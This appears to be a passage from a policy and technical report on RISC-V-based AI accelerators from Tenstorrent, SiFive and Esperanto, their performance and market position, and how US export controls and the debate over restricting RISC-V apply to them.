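Tenstorrent's largest demonstration used 16 of its Galaxy servers, each with 32 Blackhole chips. In June 2026, the EE Times article *Jim Keller* reported that the servers ran DeepSeek-671B, a language model with 671 billion weights, at up to 350 tokens per second per user with 32 users. That is up to 11,200 tokens per second in total, or about 22 per chip.

Keller said that, with enough chips, a model fits into their fast on-chip memory. A Blackhole chip with 120 Tensix cores has about 180 megabytes of this memory, so 512 chips have 92 gigabytes. DeepSeek-671B needs 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which would take about 3,700 chips. The demonstration must therefore have read most of the weights from GDDR6.

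Moritz and Dong, who are outside Tenstorrent, ran a more controlled comparison. They used the same serving program and the same 8-bit models on one Blackhole card and one TPU v6e, a Google AI accelerator.

| Measurement | Blackhole P150 | TPU v6e | TPU's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 512 | 1,638 | 3.2× |
| Qwen3-8B, one user (tokens/s) | 44.2 | 130.6 | 3.0× |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 users (tokens/s) | 407.6 | 1,270.1 | 3.1× |
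| Qwen3-8B, wait for first token (ms) | 253.5 | 108.2 | 2.3× |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one user (tokens/s) | 37.1 | 119.7 | 3.2× |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 16 users (tokens/s) | 206.3 | 1,177.6 | 5.7× |

For a single user, the TPU's lead is close to its advantage in memory bandwidth. Qwen3-8B occupies about 8 gigabytes, so memory bandwidth limits Blackhole to at most 64 tokens per second, and the card reached 44. Blackhole's cheaper, lower-bandwidth memory therefore explains most of the single-user gap, but it does not explain the larger gap for Qwen3.5-9B with 16 users. Blackhole could still be good value, since Tenstorrent listed the P150 at $1,399 in April 2025, but Moritz and Dong did not compare costs.

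Speed does not increase in proportion to the number of chips. With another serving program, Qwen3-8B ran at 47 tokens per second on one chip and 124 on four, a 2.65-fold gain. Four chips can share the work of reading the weights, but other steps, such as exchanging results and choosing the next token, do not get four times faster. The larger Qwen3-14B gained 3.09-fold, which fits Keller's view that the design suits big models.

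Tenstorrent's software is less mature than its presentations suggest. Vartanians reports that 90% of randomly chosen models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ran on a Tenstorrent workstation. Moritz and Dong found that the company's software had "very limited compatibility" with existing programs in JAX and PyTorch, the two main frameworks for neural networks. They wrote nearly 400 patches that change more than 50,000 lines. On three models, their fastest version generated text for one user 19% to 94% faster than Tenstorrent's own software, although their number formats differed. Their work supports Keller's argument for openness, because outsiders could not have made these repairs to closed software.

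Results on scientific programs vary even more. In *Accelerating Gravitational N-Body Simulations Using the RISC-V-Based Tenstorrent Wormhole* (2025), a card with Wormhole, Blackhole's predecessor, simulated the motion of stars more than twice as fast as a well-optimised CPU program and used about half the energy. In *Exploring spectral element methods on the Tenstorrent RISC-V accelerator* (2026), the same type of card barely beat a single CPU core on a physics calculation, even though it used lower-precision numbers. The second program was an initial port, so better code may narrow the difference between the two results.

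### Tenstorrent's customers and money

In April, Tenstorrent (2026) announced that its Blackhole Galaxy server was generally available. Keller told EE Times in June that the company was building 1,000 of these servers and had sold at least half, and that ten customers had them on site. A thousand servers contain 32,000 chips, while Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips by March.

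Keller said some buyers had placed $100 million orders with Nvidia, faced a year's wait, and bought a $20 million Tenstorrent machine in the meantime. Those sales depend partly on Nvidia's shortages and may not last if Nvidia catches up with demand. The other buyers he named were governments and large AI laboratories that want control over their own hardware and software. The biggest customer so far is ai&, a Japanese company whose chief executive used to work at Tenstorrent, so its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a company with no ties to Tenstorrent. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B*, the trading firm Virtu Financial uses Galaxy servers and the data-centre operator Equinix offers them to its customers. Tenstorrent also licenses its CPU and AI designs, and has named LG, Samsung and the Korean chip company BOS Semiconductors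 as customers.

On 15 June 2026, Singh reported for Reuters that Qualcomm was in talks to buy Tenstorrent for $8 billion to $10 billion. The figure came from The Information, a technology news site, and Reuters could not verify it. Keller declined to comment on reported bids from Qualcomm and Intel. He confirmed only that he had met both companies' chief executives to offer them Tenstorrent's designs, and that Tenstorrent aimed to go public.

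Tenstorrent instead raised $1.5 billion in October. Harold (2026), in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion*, values the company at $6.2 billion including the new money. That is below the price in the Qualcomm report but more than twice its December 2024 valuation. The company plans to use the money to produce Galaxy servers in volume, expand abroad and develop its licensable designs. In November, Design & Reuse's *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts* described the Canadian government as another possible source of income.

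### SiFive's control cores

SiFive leaves building chips to its customers, many of whom design their own matrix engine and need a processor core to control it. SiFive offers the cores in its Intelligence family for this job, under the name "accelerator control unit."

A customer could use a fixed control circuit instead, or leave the work to the host CPU. Clifton Robin, a marketing director at SiFive, argues that a fixed circuit is hard to change when algorithms change, and that a distant host adds delay (Jon Peddie Research, *SiFive makes the case for RISC-V as the control layer*, 2026). Robin is selling the alternative, but Meta's experience supports his point about fixed circuits. Its programmable cores ran new operations that MTIA 2i's fixed circuits did not support.

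Control through a shared bus can also be slow. SiFive's cores avoid the bus with three direct connections, which xpu.pub's *SiFive Adds to Intelligence Family* describes:

- SSCI, the scalar coprocessor interface, connects the accelerator to the core's ordinary registers. The customer defines a custom instruction, and the core can use it to pass the accelerator a value such as the address of a block of data.
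- VCIX, the vector coprocessor interface, does the same for the vector registers. The core can convert a row of numbers to another format, or apply a function to it, and hand the whole row to the accelerator.
- The core local port lets the core read and write the accelerator's own memory.

VCIX carries 1,024 bits at a time on the X200 series, which includes the X280, and 2,048 bits on the larger X300 series. Both widths are twice the length of the core's vector registers. The X100 series is smaller and suits low-power devices.

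Google is the best-known user of these cores. According to Jon Peddie Research, its data centres already use the X200 series as an "AI compute host". The article doesn't give the number of chips or cite a statement from Google, so the scale of this use is unknown.

SiFive (2025) launched the second generation of the family in September 2025 and expected the first chips in the second quarter of 2026. It also announced that two large American semiconductor companies had adopted the X100 series. An October 2026 article by Jon Peddie Research mentions an X100 licence but no finished second-generation chip.

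### The XM matrix engine

Customers without their own matrix engine can license SiFive's. An XM cluster connects four X300-series cores to one matrix engine. The scalar part of a core fetches each matrix instruction. As in the proposed VME standard, the engine takes its inputs from the vector registers and stores the results in its own accumulators. The cores' vector units handle the other layers of the network. An optional circuit computes the exponentials needed for SoftMax and can speed up some AI programs by 80%, according to xpu.pub.

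SiFive says an XM cluster peaks at 16 TOPS per gigahertz with 8-bit integers, or about 8,000 multiply-adds per clock cycle. That is roughly four times the rate of a Tensix core's matrix engine. At 2 GHz, one cluster would reach 32 TOPS. MTIA 2i peaks at 354 TOPS with 8-bit integers, so a chip would need about eleven XM clusters, or 44 cores, to match it.

Matching the peak is easier than building the rest of the chip. Each cluster can take in 1 terabyte of data per second, so eleven at full rate would need 11 terabytes per second. The customer has to design the on-chip memory and network that supply this data, choose the external memory, and pay for manufacturing. An XM licence saves the customer from designing the matrix engine and its control cores, but most of the other costs of an AI chip remain.

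Customers may also find it hard to switch suppliers, because Andes, SiFive's main rival in vector cores, builds a smaller matrix unit into each core and uses its own matrix instructions.

SiFive also wants to supply the host CPU. It has joined Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme and announced BigSky, a server on which data-centre companies can port and tune their software for RISC-V. SiFive and AMD used BigSky to demonstrate ROCm 10.0, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. AMD's GPUs could therefore work with a RISC-V host, as Nvidia's GPUs are due to do.

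### Esperanto's thousand cores

Tenstorrent and SiFive both attach RISC-V cores to a large matrix engine. Esperanto spread the arithmetic across the cores instead. Its chip, the ET-SoC-1, has 34 tiles of 32 small cores called Minions, or 1,088 in total, according to *Esperanto lives on at AINekko*. Each Minion runs two threads (separate streams of instructions). One tile appears to be a spare for manufacturing defects, which would leave 1,056 Minions in use. Four larger cores, called Maxions, are in a separate tile.

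Tenstorrent's and Esperanto's chips are both grids of tiles connected by a network, but they handle memory differently. Each of Tenstorrent's Tensix cores has its own address space, and its programs must explicitly copy data from elsewhere. The tiles in Esperanto's ET-SoC-1 share one address space, which is closer to how an ordinary multicore processor works.

The ET-SoC-1's external memory would limit its speed in text generation. The chip has 32 gigabytes of LPDDR4x over a 256-bit connection, the same capacity and width as Blackhole's GDDR6. But LPDDR4x carries at most about 4.3 gigabits per second on each wire, so the total bandwidth is about 137 gigabytes per second, roughly a quarter of Blackhole's. At that bandwidth, an 8-gigabyte model could generate at most 17 tokens per second for one user.

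Esperanto's design has since passed to another company, AINekko. Researchers still use the chip, and Neale and Brown published their measurements of it in November 2026.

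## Does RISC-V make more AI compute available?

RISC-V makes an AI chip easier to design, but it does not increase the number of chips factories can make. A finished chip needs an instruction set, core designs, software, manufactured wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips), memory and, for the fastest chips, advanced packaging. RISC-V helps with the first two, does little for software, and does not increase the supply of wafers, memory or packaging.

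### Instruction set and core designs

Arm can set a high price or refuse changes to its cores, as Tenstorrent found, but chip designers can use RISC-V without anyone's permission. They can design their own cores or license finished ones from SiFive, Andes, Tenstorrent or Alibaba. If one supplier raises its prices, ordinary programs will run on another's cores, though programs that use custom or matrix instructions are harder to move.

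The saving is modest, because control cores take up only a few per cent of the area of a chip such as Blackhole. Most of the design work goes into the multipliers, the on-chip network and the connections to memory, and the RISC-V standard supplies none of these. Google had its own AI chips, called TPUs, in its data centres by 2015 without RISC-V, and Meta's first MTIA used an Arm core as its main controller. RISC-V lets more companies try to build AI chips and gives them more freedom to modify the cores.

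### Software

Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They write a model in PyTorch, which passes each operation to code written for the chip in the machine. On an Nvidia GPU, that code comes mostly from libraries Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. Another vendor can supply its own versions, and the model runs unchanged. But PyTorch has more than a thousand operations, and one that is missing or slow can stop or slow the whole model.

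Kernels written directly in CUDA are harder to move. A CUDA kernel describes the work of one thread, and the GPU runs thousands of threads, switching between them while some wait for memory. A Tensix core needs separate programs for transferring data and for computing, so developers must redesign a CUDA kernel to move it to Blackhole.

Triton reduces this work because its programs describe operations on blocks of data and leave the threads and transfers to a compiler. Most of the Triton programs that Meta moved to MTIA 2i worked directly, but Meta wrote that compiler for its own chip and models. Outsiders have had more trouble, as Moritz and Dong's repairs to Tenstorrent's software show.

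The instruction set makes little difference to any of this. Two RISC-V accelerators with different matrix units need different kernels. Nvidia announced in 2025 that it planned to support RISC-V host CPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's CUDA platform now supports RISC-V*, 2025). This extends CUDA to more machines but leaves the GPU code unchanged. Open software also doesn't require an open instruction set. Alibaba's Zhenwu AI chips use the company's own architecture, but Alibaba released their software as open source in July 2026 (Wang, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*, 2026).

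Better software can still get more compute from existing chips. Meta spent eight months working on one recommendation model and its software, and achieved a 3.6-fold gain on the same MTIA 2i chips.

### Wafers, memory and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It also manufactures MTIA 2i, Blackhole and Esperanto's ET-SoC-1, on its 5-, 6- and 7-nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area). A RISC-V chip made on the same process as a GPU uses wafers that could have become GPUs. Blackhole uses an older process, so it competes less directly for wafers with Nvidia's newest GPUs and can add to the total supply of compute, but it needs more silicon and electricity for the same work than it would on a newer process.

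Memory is the tightest limit on AI compute in late 2026. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. Tenstorrent uses GDDR6 and MTIA 2i uses LPDDR, so neither needs HBM. But HBM, GDDR and LPDDR are all forms of DRAM, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply. When they devote more of their factories to HBM, less capacity remains for the other types. Phones use LPDDR, and IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026. A chip designer who avoids HBM therefore avoids the scarcest type of memory but is still affected by the wider shortage.

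Avoiding HBM saves some factory capacity, because a gigabyte of HBM takes more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, but it also means less memory bandwidth per chip. Matching the memory bandwidth of one MTIA 400, which uses HBM, would take about 18 Blackhole chips with a total of 576 gigabytes of GDDR6.

HBM also requires advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor on a shared base inside one package. TSMC does much of this packaging too. MTIA 2i and Blackhole avoid this step by using separate memory chips on a circuit board. Meta's newer chips use HBM, so they need the same scarce parts as Nvidia's.

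### Competition with Nvidia

Even with a fixed number of wafers, RISC-V could help by giving buyers an alternative to Nvidia. Coburn and colleagues give unpredictable GPU supply as one of Meta's reasons for building MTIA. A company with its own chip can keep expanding when GPUs arrive late, and MTIA 2i's 44% cost saving gives Meta more bargaining power with Nvidia. Smaller buyers can get some of the same benefit from Tenstorrent. Before Blackhole's release, Shilov argued in *Chip design legend Jim Keller aims for Tenstorrent wins* that new companies would find it easier to serve niches that Nvidia neglects than to compete with it directly.

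Bargaining power mostly affects who gets the chips and at what price. During a shortage, a discount for one buyer does not increase the number of GPUs. Competition raises the total supply of AI compute only if the new designs use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise produce no AI chips, such as older processes, or if orders for them lead manufacturers to expand.

RISC-V-based accelerators are still a small part of the market. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That data-centre revenue is roughly $108 billion, or $1.2 billion a day. Tenstorrent is private and does not publish comparable accounts, but its production gives a rough ceiling on its sales. In June it was building Galaxy servers containing 32,000 chips. If each chip sold for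 ten times the $1,399 list price of a P150 card, the batch would bring in about $450 million, equal to about nine hours of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

Meta's hundreds of thousands of chips add more compute, but they do not appear in sales figures because Meta does not sell them. Three MTIA 2i chips roughly match one GPU, so 100,000 of them could replace about 33,000 GPUs on the recommendation models that suit them. That would free those GPUs for other work, but the gain comes from Meta's design and TSMC's wafers rather than from RISC-V.

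### Chinese RISC-V chips

Chinese companies have an additional reason to use RISC-V, since no foreign supplier can withdraw it. Alibaba's XuanTie cores are the best-known Chinese line. TMTPost's *阿里达摩院孟建熠：玄铁芯片目前已经稳定出货超60亿颗* (2026) cites the chief scientist of Alibaba's DAMO Academy as saying that more than 6 billion XuanTie chips had shipped by October 2026. This figure does not measure AI compute, because it is not limited to AI chips and the line also includes processors for cars.

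The XuanTie C950 is closer to AI work. DonanımHaber's *Alibaba, Nvidia'yı izliyor* reports that it can run a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model locally, and that TSMC reportedly makes it on a 5-nanometre process. Running a model of that size is progress for RISC-V software. But CPUs usually have much less memory bandwidth than data-centre accelerators, so a model that runs on one may generate text slowly. If TSMC does make it, the chip also shows that an open instruction set does little for independence in manufacturing.

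Alibaba relies on its Zhenwu chips, its main alternative to Nvidia's, for large-scale AI. Alibaba says the latest, the Zhenwu V900, has about three times the performance of its predecessor, and plans mass production for the first quarter of 2027. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) describes the V900's architecture as proprietary. The chip may contain RISC-V control cores, as Nvidia's GPUs do, but it does not appear to depend on RISC-V for its arithmetic.

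### What US export rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips. Its main category for them is called 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the definition. It rests on a quantity called total processing performance (TPP):

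TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per number

Datasheets usually count a multiply-add as two operations, so TPP is normally the advertised TOPS or TFLOPS multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A second tier covers some chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a lower performance density.

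MTIA 400 peaks at 12,000 TFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 48,000, ten times the main threshold. The definition covers GPUs, neural processors and other accelerators regardless of their instruction set, so replacing the chip's RISC-V cores with Arm cores would not change the result.

The rules for manufacturers depend on how a chip is made. If a factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or newer, it must presume that the chip falls under the strictest controls. The 2025 text gives several ways to overcome this presumption. An approved designer can vouch for the chip's performance, or the factory can attest that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For exports in 2027, that limit rises to 35 billion if the chip has no HBM.

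On 19 November 2026, a new Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), left fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, such as China. TSMC would have to apply that presumption to a 5-nanometre XuanTie processor as it would to an Arm one.

The same rule covers rented computing. Before it, US controls did not stop foreign data centres from renting out chips that their customers could not import, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At peak performance, 250 MTIA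 400 chips would reach that threshold.

### The dispute over restricting RISC-V

Some US lawmakers wanted to control work on the instruction set as well. Members of both parties argued in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Select Committee on the CCP, 2023) that RISC-V lets Chinese companies design advanced chips without a US licence. They pointed to growing Chinese membership of RISC-V International and to a report that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. Their main concern was the expertise of American engineers, who do much of the work on the standard, so they wanted Americans to obtain an export licence before working with China on it.

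Opponents reply that nobody can withdraw a published standard. RISC-V International moved its headquarters to Switzerland in 2020, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the US government cannot stop the organisation from publishing specifications or admitting Chinese members. Export law also has an exception that protects open projects. *Understanding “RISC-y Business”* (Mitchell, 2023) argues that Congress could not remove this exception entirely without greatly damaging the software industry, but could target RISC-V specifically.

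This reply is weaker against the lawmakers' request, because the government could restrict American participation without withdrawing the standard. CSET accepts this but doubts it would slow China much, since development would probably continue without American companies. It cites the 2019 controls on Huawei, which forced US companies out of telecoms standards bodies until the government made an exception. CSET does see a future risk. Ordinary CPUs may eventually exceed the performance thresholds, and an open instruction set would then help Chinese companies design their own, though they would still need a factory able to make them.

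The latest official statement on RISC-V appears to date from April 2024, when the Commerce Department told the lawmakers it was "working to review potential risks" and would have to avoid harming US companies in international RISC-V groups, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US reviews risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024). Congress has since turned to other measures. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes four bills that lawmakers were promoting in November 2026. They concern chip exports, chip tracking, chipmaking equipment and remote access, and none targets an instruction set.

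### Implications for controls on AI compute

RISC-V does not let a country avoid controls on manufacturing. A Chinese designer with a free instruction set still needs TSMC or a comparable factory, or a domestic factory with advanced equipment, which US controls have also restricted since 2022. But denying Chinese companies Arm or x86 licences will achieve less as RISC-V software improves.

Cheaper design could cause more trouble for export controls that rely on performance thresholds. A chip with six of SiFive's XM clusters running at 2 GHz would have a TPP of 1,536, just below the lowest threshold in 3A090. About 31 of these chips would match one MTIA 400 in peak arithmetic, but the new limit on remote access would not count them because it covers only chips in the controlled categories and related products. Linking so many small chips would waste some of their performance, and each would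 need its own memory. Companies could also build such chips with other instruction sets, but licensable RISC-V designs make this easier for new firms.

A government that relies on watching Nvidia and a few other sellers will therefore see less of the market as more companies design chips. Chip factories, packaging companies and memory makers remain few, and every fast AI chip depends on them. Controls on these manufacturers cover RISC-V chips without a special rule, provided they know who their customers are and what the finished chips can do.
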